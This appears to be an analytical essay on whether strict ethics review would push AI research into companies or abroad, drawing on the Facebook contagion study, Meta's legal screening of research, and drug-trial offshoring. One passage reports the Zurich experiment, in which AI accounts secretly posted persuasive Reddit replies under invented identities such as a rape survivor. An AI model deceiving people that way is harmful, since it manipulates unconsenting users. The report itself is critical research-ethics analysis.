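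A better test would follow universities that adopt strict review and compare their graduates and staff with those of similar universities that don't. If 65% of a department's AI graduates normally join companies and strict review raised this to 75%, which would be a large effect, it would take about 170 graduates to detect the rise reliably by the usual statistical standards. A department that produces ten a year would need 17 years, by which time the AI job market would have changed several times. Several universities acting together could get an answer sooner. Even then, the test would only track where people work, so it would miss projects that move to companies while the researchers stay at their universities.

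The existing migration would influence the effect of strict review if universities adopted it, because every graduate who joins a company gives the supervisor who stayed one more place to send a project. Strict review of all AI work would also burden technical researchers most. They are probably the researchers companies most want to hire, they find ethics compliance harder than their colleagues do, and many of them would be facing a review committee for the first time.

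AI researchers who remain in universities either turned down the offers that drew others away or never received them. Some presumably stayed because they like choosing their own questions, and a committee that can refuse or redesign a project takes away part of that freedom. Strict review might therefore push out people who did not leave for better pay and bigger computers. We can't estimate how many from past migration, because it happened when committees reviewed very little AI research.

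## What review does an AI experiment get inside a company?

An experiment that moves to a company usually no longer goes through an IRB, because the Common Rule mainly covers federally funded research. Managers, lawyers, privacy staff and sometimes an ethics committee can still stop it. The effect of displacement depends largely on what these reviewers look for and whether anyone outside the company can check their decisions.

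The fullest evidence comes from Facebook, now called Meta. Its research caused public scandals in 2014 and 2021, and both times outsiders learned something about how the company approves studies.

### The Facebook experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in their News Feed, a stream of friends' posts selected by an algorithm, to test whether emotions spread between people who have no direct contact. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, ran the experiment and wrote it up with Jeffrey Hancock, a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory, Hancock's former graduate student. PNAS published the paper in June 2014. A month later, the journal's editor-in-chief warned in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent.

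Facebook ran two experiments at the same time. One hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words, and the other hid some that contained negative words. Each time a user loaded the page, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number. The posts were still visible on the friends' own pages. Software sorted the posts by looking for words on a list, so the researchers never read them. Each experiment had a control group whose members had a similar proportion of posts hidden at random.

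Among people who saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points as a share of everything they wrote, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. When Facebook hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. A change of 0.1 points is one word in a thousand, which Kramer and colleagues could detect because their users wrote more than 122 million words that week.

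The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of Matthew Salganik's social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, the two main complaints were that participants had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms of service and that no independent body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics.

### Why Cornell's IRB did not review it

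Cornell replied that its IRB had no study to review, because Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had access only to the results. The board had concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on people. Under HHS guidance, it matters whose staff deal with the participants or obtain their identifiable information, and here they were Facebook's. The political scientist could use the same arrangement by keeping her post and letting a chatbot company collect the data.

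The public accounts of the Facebook study don't quite agree, as The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) showed by setting them side by side. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research. Cornell described Hancock and Guillory's role as initial discussions, analysis of the results and work on the paper. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper for PNAS, told a reporter that the authors had reported approval from their university's IRB, which had considered the data a "pre-existing dataset". Cornell said that no review had been required, not that its IRB had approved the study.

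Cornell also changed its wording, having first denied that Hancock had access to "any data at any time". In the version in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Facebook Offers Apology Following News Feed Study Involving Cornell Professor* (2014), published that October, Cornell denied only that he had access to "individual, identifiable data".

Fiske had chaired an IRB for a decade and decided that the journal should not second-guess Cornell's IRB, which had relied on the fact that Facebook had done the work. Nobody outside Facebook had examined the experiment before it ran.

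Michael Luca of Harvard Business School, who had obtained approval for similar covert experiments on other companies' websites, told Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users, Faces Blowback* that a university review board probably would have approved Facebook's experiment. He said consent isn't necessary for research that manipulates people subtly without overtly lying to them and causes only minor harm. Michelle Meyer, a scholar of research ethics, said federal policy did not require Cornell's board to review the study, as VentureBeat's *Cornell University* reported.

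The case is therefore poor evidence of displacement. Only Facebook could alter News Feed, and the company was already testing changes to it, so it would probably have run this experiment whatever Cornell's rules had been. But the case shows that a professor can help design a study of nearly 700,000 people without the university's committee reviewing it, and without anyone clearly breaking a federal rule.

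### More review or less publication?

Facebook announced changes to how it reviews research in October 2014. In *Research at Facebook*, Schroepfer (2014), the company's chief technology officer, wrote that it had been "unprepared for the reaction" to its study, and that the study should have had more extensive review by more senior people. Proposals about particular groups, such as people of a certain age, or about deeply personal matters, such as emotions, would now need enhanced review before they began. The review panel would include senior researchers and engineering, legal, privacy and policy staff. Projects with academics would also get further review.

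Meyer (2014), in *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*, welcomed the company's promise to keep publishing but doubted that more review was necessarily better. She argued that IRBs are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, and feared that companies were copying an unhealthy system without thinking. She asked whether Facebook's review panel had any training in research ethics and whether a data scientist could appeal if it rejected a project arbitrarily. She was most alarmed by Schroepfer's remark that Facebook should have considered non-experimental methods. A randomized experiment is the best way to find out what causes what, and it isn't always riskier for users than an observational study.

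She also couldn't see why work with academics needed extra review. The rule gives a product team a reason to leave academics out, and a team without them has less reason to publish. Facebook would then still run the experiment, but fewer people would learn about it.

Several people predicted something like this in 2014. The bioethicist Eric Meslin told Relias Media's *Special Report* that criticism of Facebook could "drive research underground". A comment in *Nature* was titled *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground*. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, pointed out that Facebook was one of the few companies of its kind that published any results, and expected the controversy to change this. Salganik later wrote only that the criticism "may have had" this effect.

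These were guesses, and nobody seems to have tested them by counting the experiments that Facebook's staff published each year before and after 2014. The increase in review, by contrast, is documented. Company research has not vanished from the journals. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, such as earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those papers did not disclose them. The ties belonged to a select group of scientists with long relationships with companies, and papers with ties were less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. This is a correlation, and it can't be traced to the events of 2014. But it suggests that counting publications would miss part of the problem, because companies and their collaborators could keep publishing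 while avoiding the questions most likely to cause another scandal.

Other companies were slow to copy Facebook's panel. Some years later, *A push for meaningful corporate data research ethics reviews is underway*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, still found little sign that standard practice for evaluating projects in advance had caught up with modern uses of data. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had just begun a two-year project to define what a company's ethics review should involve.

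### What a company board takes from an IRB

Facebook modelled its research review panel on university IRBs and hired a former IRB manager from Stanford to run the process, according to Consumerist's *Facebook Now Has An Internal Panel Reviewing Research On You* (2016). *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) gives the company's own description. Employees had to propose any research to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics, who could quickly approve ordinary product tests, such as a change in the colour of a button. Sensitive proposals went to an extended review group of five.

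| | American IRB | Facebook's extended review group, as Jackman described it |
|---|---|---|
| Members | At least five, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution | Five experts in research, ethics, law and policy |
| What it reviews | Non-exempt research on people that the Common Rule or university policy covers | Sensitive proposals, and any others a research lead sends |
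| How it approves | Majority of members present | Agreement of the full group |
| Benefits it weighs | Benefits to participants and the value of the knowledge | Benefits to Facebook, its users and society |
| Consent | Required unless the board waives it | No stated rule |

The company's system was stricter in some respects. All research went through at least one reviewer, whoever paid for it, whereas an American university may have no duty to review a privately funded study. A single member of the group could block a proposal. The group could also consider long-range effects on society, which an IRB is not supposed to do.

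But the company left out the parts of an IRB that protect participants from the institution. Jackman mentions no outside member, although the group often asked external experts for advice. She also mentions no consent rule and no government office that could inspect the files. The group counted benefits to Facebook in a study's favour, whereas an IRB isn't supposed to count a university's own interests, such as grants and prestige.

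Researchers hardly need to relabel their work as product testing under this design, because most research at Facebook really was product testing, which the quick route was for. The research lead decided which proposals raised ethical questions, and the 2012 experiment could have looked like a routine ranking test to someone who didn't notice the word "emotional".

### When lawyers are the reviewers

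In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked internal documents, including research on the harm the company's products did to teenagers. *Former Meta researchers*, an AFP report on a Senate hearing in September 2025, describes later allegations by six current and former Meta researchers that the company responded by having lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive studies. Most of the details concern virtual reality headsets.

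Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for more than six years, told senators in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that lawyers reviewed research at every stage in areas the company considered sensitive. They told him that some studies couldn't go ahead because it would be risky for Meta to have the information, and that others had to collect less incriminating data. They also ruled out certain analyses and decided which colleagues could see a report. With rare exceptions, he claimed, lawyers edited the results of every report he published internally after Haugen's leak.

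In one case, Sattizahn's team interviewed a mother about sexual harm to a child under 13. The team avoided interviewing the child or collecting identifying details, and he wrote that the mother gave verifiable consent. Meta erased the data. A spokesperson said privacy laws require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. Sattizahn replied that those laws did not apply, and that Meta had called the data "too risky" to keep.

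Meta denies the general charge. It said that lawyers did not edit results and that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being on its virtual reality platforms since 2022. Sattizahn answered that the six researchers had done many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they complained about. Savage (2025), another former Meta researcher, also told senators that lawyers had prevented some work and edited other work to obscure its findings. The six gave sworn declarations and supplied thousands of pages of documents. The allegations therefore rest on more than one employee's complaint, but they are still one side's account.

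*Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, from Senator Blackburn's office, describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that required additional advance review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. Schroepfer's 2014 rules also required extra review for studies of particular age groups and deeply personal subjects. If the allegations are true, the purpose of this extra review may have shifted from protecting the people studied to protecting the company.

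This evidence suggests that companies do review their research. If Sattizahn is right, Meta had strict review, but by lawyers instead of a committee. The lawyers looked for legal risk to the company, whereas an IRB looks for harm to participants. These concerns sometimes overlap, since a company that gets sued for hurting its users has a reason not to hurt them. But they can lead to different decisions when a harmless study might reveal that a product is dangerous. An IRB would probably approve careful interviews with parents, while a lawyer might worry that they would lead to a lawsuit.

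A project that moves to such a company may therefore be no more dangerous to its participants, which keeps its relative hazard low. But it can lose much of its value if the company suppresses the results.

### Two uses of one forum

University reviews sometimes fail too. A recent example involved AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds, which gives researchers an unusually convenient measure of persuasion.

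Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum without telling anyone there. They described the method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The system assigned each new post at random to one of three kinds of reply. One used only the post itself. Another also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from the person's earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas, which users award to replies that change their view. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, which another model judged in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner before an account posted it.

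The AI replies won deltas 17% of the time in the basic version, 18% in the personalized version and 9% in the trained version, compared with about 3% for human replies. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If people were more likely to delete a discussion that had gone badly, the result would be biased. The comparison with human replies is also uneven, because the AI replies were each picked as the best of 16, while the human figure comes from ordinary replies on the forum. The gap between personalized and basic replies was about one percentage point, well within the margin of error, so profiling people without their knowledge produced no detectable benefit.

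The accounts sometimes used invented personal histories. One posed as a rape survivor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. In their instructions to the profiling model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

According to Swissinfo, a researcher submitted the study to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024, as one of four planned studies and the only one with AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The team did not tell the forum's users about the study until it had finished, and broke a rule against undisclosed AI comments.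 According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the team admitted breaking the rule and argued that the importance of the subject justified it.

The Zurich committee could not have stopped the researchers. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are recommendations and "not legally binding", and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The team nevertheless wrote in its draft that the committee had approved the study. An American IRB with authority over the same study could have refused it or made disclosure a condition of approval. The Zurich case is therefore often a misleading example in arguments about strict review, because the committee could only advise.

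After the experiment, the university still had more control than outsiders would have over a company, and the forum's moderators knew where to complain. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the principal investigator received a warning, although the university stood by its approval. The researchers dropped their plans to publish, and the committee promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before future experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

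OpenAI used existing posts from the same forum for the safety reports it published with new models in late 2024 and early 2025. Its models wrote replies to the posts, but OpenAI did not put these replies on the forum. Instead, human testers rated how persuasive they were, alongside replies that real users had written. OpenAI reported that models such as o1 and o3-mini were more persuasive than roughly 80 to 90% of the human replies. The people who wrote the original posts had not agreed to this use, but nobody tried to change their minds or lied to them about who was writing.

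The Zurich team intervened in the lives of people who didn't know they were in an experiment, and OpenAI did not. This difference matters more than whether a university or a company ran the project. A university IRB would probably have considered OpenAI's test exempt or outside its remit, since the posts were public and the subject was the model. The main danger in such work is that someone might later use its findings to manipulate people, and HHS tells IRBs not to consider that.

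OpenAI's test was also part of a safety policy that the company had written and could change itself. In April 2025, the month the Zurich experiment became public, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as through its rules on how customers may use its models. No outside committee had to approve the change, though OpenAI may have had good reasons for it.

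A newer study suggests that researchers have an alternative to laboratory tests and secret experiments on strangers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

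Kalla concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. The study also tested hidden persuasion on enrolled participants over two months, which weakens the Zurich team's claim that its rule-breaking was necessary. However, a private chatbot is not the same as a stranger on a forum, and enrolled participants may behave differently from people who don't know anyone is watching.

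### What outsiders can see

Facebook's users learned about the 2012 experiment nearly two and a half years after it ended, and only because the researchers published it. The Zurich team told the moderators within weeks of finishing, but some users had argued with the accounts five months before that, and the team reported that nobody on the forum had raised the suspicion that AI was writing the comments. These delays did not prolong either experiment, since both stopped on schedule. But when a company tests persuasive features continuously, the testing has no scheduled end, and nobody outside the company would know when to complain.

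AI companies have also become less open about their models by one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may be because the 2025 index used new criteria and covered some new companies. The index measures disclosure about models, so a firm could score well while disclosing nothing about experiments on its users.

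Governments have started to require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force in January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by demanding documents and imposing fines. The code of practice under the Act names harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, so European officials may ask a company how persuasive its chatbot is.

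None of these laws creates a general equivalent of an IRB. They deal mainly with the dangers of a model, and companies can run most experiments without an official's approval. The AI Act exempts most research and testing on a model before its release, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company needs a national authority's approval to test certain high-risk systems, such as hiring software, in those conditions, although 30 days without a response can count as approval. California's law focuses on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It protects employees who report dangers on that scale, but would probably not protect a researcher who revealed that her employer was secretly testing political arguments on its users.

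## What did ethics dumping in clinical trials involve?

Drug companies moved many trials to poorer countries from the late 1990s onwards, and critics have long accused them of doing it partly to escape strict ethics committees. The evidence on this is better than any available for AI, because a company that wants to sell a drug has to tell regulators where it ran the main trials. Outsiders can therefore examine individual cases and count patients by country.

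### The term and its two forms

The European Commission coined the term "ethics dumping" and defined it as the exportation of "research practices that would not be accepted in Europe on ...", as quoted in *Exportation of unethical practices to low and middle income countries* (Novoa-Heckel, Bernabe and Linares, 2017). According to the same paper, "dumping" seems to come from trade, where it means exporting goods below their home price. The New Economy's *Medical research is conducted in developing countries to avoid ethics legislation* dates the term to 2013, while *Ethics Dumping* (Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues, 2021) dates it to 2014.

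This definition leaves out motive, and the practice has two main forms. Some researchers go abroad to avoid rules, as when a European scientist experiments on wild-caught primates in Kenya because the home country would forbid it. Others don't understand the place they work in. A US-funded team developed a genetically modified banana to treat vitamin A deficiency in Uganda, which already had bananas richer in the relevant nutrient. In *What is ethics dumping?*, Doris Schroeder, a research ethicist at the University of Central Lancashire, describes an intermediate form, in which researchers knowingly accept lower standards abroad because they believe they are helping vulnerable people.

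Schroeder told The New Economy that ethics dumping requires strong ethics legislation and enforcement in one place and a lack of them in another. Abuse within one country therefore does not count, as in the Tuskegee study, where American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

Such a gap makes displacement possible but doesn't show that it happened. Schroeder and colleagues analysed 28 cases of ethics dumping. Each had to involve a partner from a rich country, an activity that the partner's country would restrict or consider unethical, and some harm or exploitation. A case could qualify without evidence that anyone would have done the study at home under lighter review. The banana project fits the criteria although nobody was trying to avoid ethics review. Because every case had to involve harm or exploitation, the collection can't show how often research abroad does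 harm.

### Unscreened women in India

Three trials in Mumbai, Osmanabad and Dindigul, which ran from the 1990s to 2015, tested whether trained health workers could screen women for cervical cancer with inexpensive materials. The US National Cancer Institute and the Gates Foundation partly funded them. Of the 374,000 women, the researchers placed 141,000 in control groups that received no screening, and 254 of those women died of cervical cancer, according to a study by Srinivasan, Johari and Jesani cited in The New Economy.

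Schroeder argues that under American legal and ethical requirements, the control groups would have received pap smears, the usual laboratory test for early signs of the disease. The New Economy goes further and claims that the US funders bypassed the usual protections by working abroad. That seems too simple, because the Common Rule also applies to federally funded research in other countries. But the rule doesn't specify what a control group must receive, so the care participants get depends largely on what reviewers consider acceptable in a given place.

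The funders could get a clear answer for less money. More women die in an unscreened group than in one that has regular smears, so any benefit of the cheap method shows up sooner and in a smaller trial. The answer would also be useful, since a poor health service might be able to afford the method.

The trial design can't be blamed for all 254 deaths, because screening would not have prevented every one and many of these women would probably have had no screening without the trials. The complaint is that the researchers knew of an effective test and followed the women for years without offering it. Van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff (2026), in *Accounting for EU external effects*, add that informed consent was missing. If so, women who might have paid for a smear elsewhere had no reason to look for one.

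The New Economy reports no reply from the funders. Schroeder uses the trials as her example of researchers who believe they are helping. They could argue that the control group lost nothing it would otherwise have had, and that a cheap test could save many lives. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on research ethics, went against this argument at the time because it required researchers to compare a new method with the best current one. However, it allowed exceptions for compelling methodological reasons, which could have been used to defend the trials.

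These trials are a poor example of displacement, although they are usually the first example people give of ethics dumping. They tested whether a cheap method would help women who had no access to cervical smears. India had far more such women than the United States, so lighter review at American universities would not have kept the trials in the country.

### The placebo trials of Seroquel

The history of Seroquel, AstraZeneca's schizophrenia drug, is much closer to displacement. The company already sold Seroquel and wanted approval for a once-daily version, Seroquel XR. *Ethics for Drug Testing in Low and Middle Income Countries* (Schipper and Weyzig, 2008), written for SOMO, a Dutch centre that investigates multinational companies, traced the trials.

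AstraZeneca said that almost all research ethics committees in Western Europe had stopped approving trials that gave schizophrenia patients a placebo. Effective drugs existed, and patients who went without them were likely to relapse. CPME (2008), which represents doctors' associations across Europe, also called such trials unethical, but it was responding to the SOMO report and had no separate evidence.

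AstraZeneca relied on two placebo trials:

- **Study 132** ran for six weeks at 39 centres in Bulgaria, Greece, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Romania, Russia and South Africa. It enrolled acutely ill patients, and 115 of them received a placebo.
- **Study 004** enrolled patients whose illness was stable, in India, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine. Its aim was to see how long they went without a relapse.

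In study 004, 36 of the 87 patients on placebo relapsed, compared with nine of the 84 on Seroquel XR. The estimated risk of relapse within six months was 68% on placebo and 14% on the drug. A safety board recommended stopping the trial early because the difference was already clear. By then about 8% of the placebo group had needed hospital treatment for worsening schizophrenia, and a 25-year-old man had killed himself after 173 days on placebo. Nobody can be sure the drug would have saved him, but the trial was designed to measure how many more patients relapsed on placebo.

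The Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board authorised AstraZeneca's Seroquel XR in August 2007, and other European countries could then recognise the decision. The national research ethics committee in the Netherlands would not have approved these trials on Dutch patients.

AstraZeneca replied that it was "compelled" to look outside Western Europe because the European and American drug agencies still required placebo trials and European committees refused them. The agencies had a scientific reason, because if a new drug and an old one do equally well, both may have failed, and a placebo group can rule that out. But the European guidance said only that placebo trials were required "in principle", and it invited companies to discuss other designs. The investigators of study 004 suggested that future trials might compare two versions of the same drug. Schipper and Weyzig conclude that European regulators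 induced the offshoring of unethical trials. This is mostly convincing, but AstraZeneca doesn't seem to have tried very hard to avoid such trials.

van Kolfschooten and colleagues attribute the location of the trials to strict laws in both the EU and the United States. The American part of this looks wrong, because Schipper and Weyzig list a placebo trial of Seroquel in adolescents with schizophrenia that had 24 US sites. In Europe, the obstacle was the judgement of ethics committees more than any statute. The Declaration of Helsinki, which EU law incorporated, allowed placebos in some circumstances.

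Moving the trials probably made them more dangerous (a relative hazard above 1), but no one has measured the relative hazard. A trial with many centres uses the same protocol everywhere, so patients in Amsterdam would also have relapsed. However, conditions around the protocol can differ. SOMO's *Ethical concerns in clinical trials in India* (2009) describes an Indian placebo trial of another schizophrenia drug, risperidone, whose patients were much more severely ill than those in similar trials in rich countries. That could have affected their ability to consent, and some may have joined to get free care. Schipper and Weyzig also cite a study of Latin American ethics committees, none of which monitored the trials they had approved.

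### How many patients were abroad

The European Medicines Agency (2013) counted where companies had recruited patients for the main, or "pivotal", trials in applications it received from 2005 to 2011. Of 897,891 patients, 38.1% were in the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Switzerland, 34.1% were in North America, and 27.8% were in the rest of the world.

The 27.8% is a share of patients, not trials, and it includes some outside developing countries, in Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan. Without those six, the figure falls to about 23%. But it leaves out Poland, Bulgaria, Romania and the other countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007, several of which hosted Seroquel trials. Adding them brings it to about 34%. The agency also left out five very large trials that would have hidden the general trends, including one with 45,852 patients in China. Putting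 all five back changes the 27.8% by less than one percentage point.

The share outside Europe and North America rose from 20% in 2005 to 34% in 2008, dropped to 23%, then reached 37% in 2011. The agency warns that a few applications can change these figures, and that most patients had entered the trials between one and five years before the company applied.

*Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2010) examined the applications that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approved in the 2008 financial year. Eighty per cent contained data from outside the United States, and 78% of participants were at foreign sites. Western Europe supplied 58% of the foreign participants, and a single Swedish trial with almost 83,000 people accounted for more than a third of all foreign participants. Very little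 of the 78% can therefore be evidence that sponsors were looking for weak rules.

The inspector general reported that the FDA inspected 1.9% of the American trial sites and 0.7% of the foreign ones. It inspected none in Peru, where 13,628 people took part. Companies testing a new drug in the United States must send their plan to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the trial, but a trial conducted entirely abroad doesn't need this step. An earlier report by the same office found that the FDA often learned of a foreign trial only when a company submitted the results.

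### Cheaper, faster or less strict

Companies had many other reasons to move trials to poorer countries. Schipper and Weyzig cite estimates that moving trials to India cut costs by 40 to 60%, and that more than 80% of trials worldwide failed to enrol patients on time. Poorer countries had many patients who had never taken a competing drug, which makes results easier to interpret. Taylor reported in *Latin American sites recruit 91% more patients than US* (2010) that sites in Latin America recruited 91% more patients each than American sites between 2005 and 2009. Some governments also require local trials before they will approve a drug.

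Weaker review was another reason to move trials abroad. Schipper and Weyzig mention faster approval of protocols, and some countries seem to have competed to offer it. India relaxed its rules on trials in January 2005, and Peru weakened its protections in 2007, months after adopting them. Novoa-Heckel and colleagues list strict regulation, cost and a shortage of patients in rich countries among the causes of ethics dumping, but don't estimate how much each contributed.

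Schipper and Weyzig's list of Seroquel trials allows a rough test. AstraZeneca ran three trials of the drug for acute mania, a severe phase of bipolar disorder. In one, all patients also took a standard mood stabiliser, so those on placebo still had treatment. In the other two, the placebo group received no treatment. Cost and speed of recruitment should have mattered about equally in all three.

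| Treatment of the placebo group | Sites | In Western Europe | In Canada | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mood stabiliser | 44 | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Placebo alone (first trial) | 38 | 4 | 0 | 34 |
| Placebo alone (second trial) | 49 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

*Acute mania trials of Seroquel. The counts by region follow from the country lists in Schipper and Weyzig.*

Half of the trial sites were in Western Europe when the placebo group received treatment, compared with 4 of 87, all in Greece, when it received none. The most likely explanation is that ethics committees there refused trials that left the placebo group untreated. Patients already taking a mood stabiliser may also have been easier to find in rich countries, and the comparison rests on only three trials, but the difference is large.

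In the same list, 20 of about 70 Seroquel trials had sites in low- and middle-income countries. Five of the 20 tested the drug against placebo in schizophrenia or acute mania with few or no sites in rich countries, and two of those five may be the same trial listed under different numbers. So ethics committees' refusals probably explain a fifth to a quarter of the Seroquel trials that went to poorer countries. The rest studied conditions such as depression and anxiety, or used designs that Western committees accepted, and most of them also had sites in rich countries.

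If the same fraction held for patients in all drug trials, 23 to 34% of whom were in poorer countries, strict review would have moved roughly 5 to 8% of all patients. That is well below the 20% in the milder case of the review model. The true figure for outright refusals is probably lower still, since psychiatric placebo trials were unusually controversial. But the estimate omits companies that left because approval was slow, which is the effect of review that people complain about most.

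### The 2001 Directive

The EU's Clinical Trials Directive, adopted in 2001 and in force from 2004, required the sponsor of every drug trial to get a favourable opinion from an ethics committee and clearance from a national authority before starting. Researchers and companies complained about the paperwork and delay. When the European Commission proposed a replacement in 2012, it reported that applications for trials in the EU had fallen by 25% between 2007 and 2011, but accepted that the Directive was not the only cause.

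The cause is hard to establish from Denmark's figures. The Danish Health and Medicines Authority received 304 applications in 2005 and 271 in 2011. Applications from companies fell from 215 to 154, while those from researchers rose from 89 to 117. If paperwork were the main problem, one would expect researchers to suffer more, because they have fewer staff to handle it. But a company can move its trial to another country and a hospital doctor usually can't, so the same pattern could appear if companies were leaving to avoid the Directive, or to find cheaper sites and faster recruitment. The Danish figures also start after the Directive came into force, so they can't be compared with earlier years.

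*Assessing the clinical trial ecosystem in Europe*, a later report from the European drug companies' association EFPIA, found that Europe's share of commercial multi-country trials fell from 25% in 2013 to 19% in 2023. Although EFPIA has an incentive to blame regulators, it concluded that approval time was not the biggest difference between Europe and the United States, and pointed to patient recruitment instead. It did suggest that China had gained early-stage trials partly through more favourable regulation and funding. The Directive probably made some companies leave, but none of these figures show how many departures it caused.

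### What carries over to AI research

Schroeder's condition would hold if universities adopted strict review of AI, because companies and many foreign universities would not have it. The conflict behind the Seroquel trials could also recur. Drug regulators demanded evidence that ethics committees would not let researchers collect, so the demand survived the refusal. Europe's AI code of practice asks developers about harmful manipulation, and a strict university committee might forbid the political scientist's persuasion study, which would help to measure it. A company would then have good reason to run something similar. Ignorance could travel as well, if her team tested political arguments in a country whose conflicts it didn't understand. (van Kolfschooten and colleagues fear a related problem, that strict European rules will push developers to collect health data in Africa.)

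Unlike clinical trials, AI research does not need patients on site. For study 132 alone, AstraZeneca had to find acutely ill people, and hospitals and psychiatrists to look after them, in eight countries. That takes months and involves many people who could object. The persuasion study recruits online and the malware paper recruits nobody, so a researcher could move either project by sending a colleague some files. Displacement would therefore be easier than in medicine and much harder to detect.

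But most of the other reasons that drew trials abroad don't apply to AI research. AI researchers don't need to go abroad to find untreated patients, and renting a powerful chip costs much the same everywhere. So fewer AI projects than drug trials might go to poorer countries, and review might be responsible for a larger share of those that did.

Drug companies also need regulators at home to accept their trial results. The European Medicines Agency applies the same ethical requirements to every trial in an application, wherever it took place, and the European Commission has made a Global Code of Conduct binding on research it funds in poor countries. Most AI research faces no such check, so researchers can publish or use their results without telling anyone how they got them.

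The harm would also fall on different people. The Indian and Seroquel trials harmed participants, most of them far from the countries whose committees would have objected, whereas malware from a project that moved abroad could attack computers anywhere, including at the university that refused the project.

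## How much research moved when other sciences tightened their rules?

Drug companies moved their trials over many years and for several reasons, so the effect of review is hard to isolate. American biology offers cleaner cases, because the government changed rules on known dates and researchers later compared the affected fields with similar ones that the rules didn't cover. They did this for embryonic stem cells and for dangerous microbes. Nobody seems to have done it for the case people cite most often, gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that may make them more harmful.

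### Stem cells after August 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can grow into any type of cell in the body, and scientists usually destroy an embryo to obtain them. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. He used money from a company, Geron, because Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the government would pay for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but not for making new lines or studying any made later. Scientists could still make and study new lines with private or state money.

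The policy therefore limited funding and did not require a committee to approve anyone's project. The government had never before made a grant for research on these cells, so the policy was not a simple tightening. Scientists lost funding they had been expecting. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, recounts that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited applications in 2000 under more generous rules, then in April 2001 cancelled the review meeting days before it was due. Bush said more than 60 cell lines would qualify, but five years later only 21 did.

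In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the policy's effect on research. They counted how many papers, in the United States and elsewhere, cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells each year. The 16 came from a list that NIH had drawn up just before the policy. The researchers did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Americans had pioneered that field in the same year, scientists thought it about as important, and the policy did not affect it. Comparing the two fields allows for other changes, such as the growth of science in Asia, that would have reduced the American share anyway.

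American stem cell research output was 51% below its expected level in 2001 and 59% below in 2002 and 2003. The gap narrowed to an average of 29% from 2004 to 2007, and was no longer statistically detectable by 2007.

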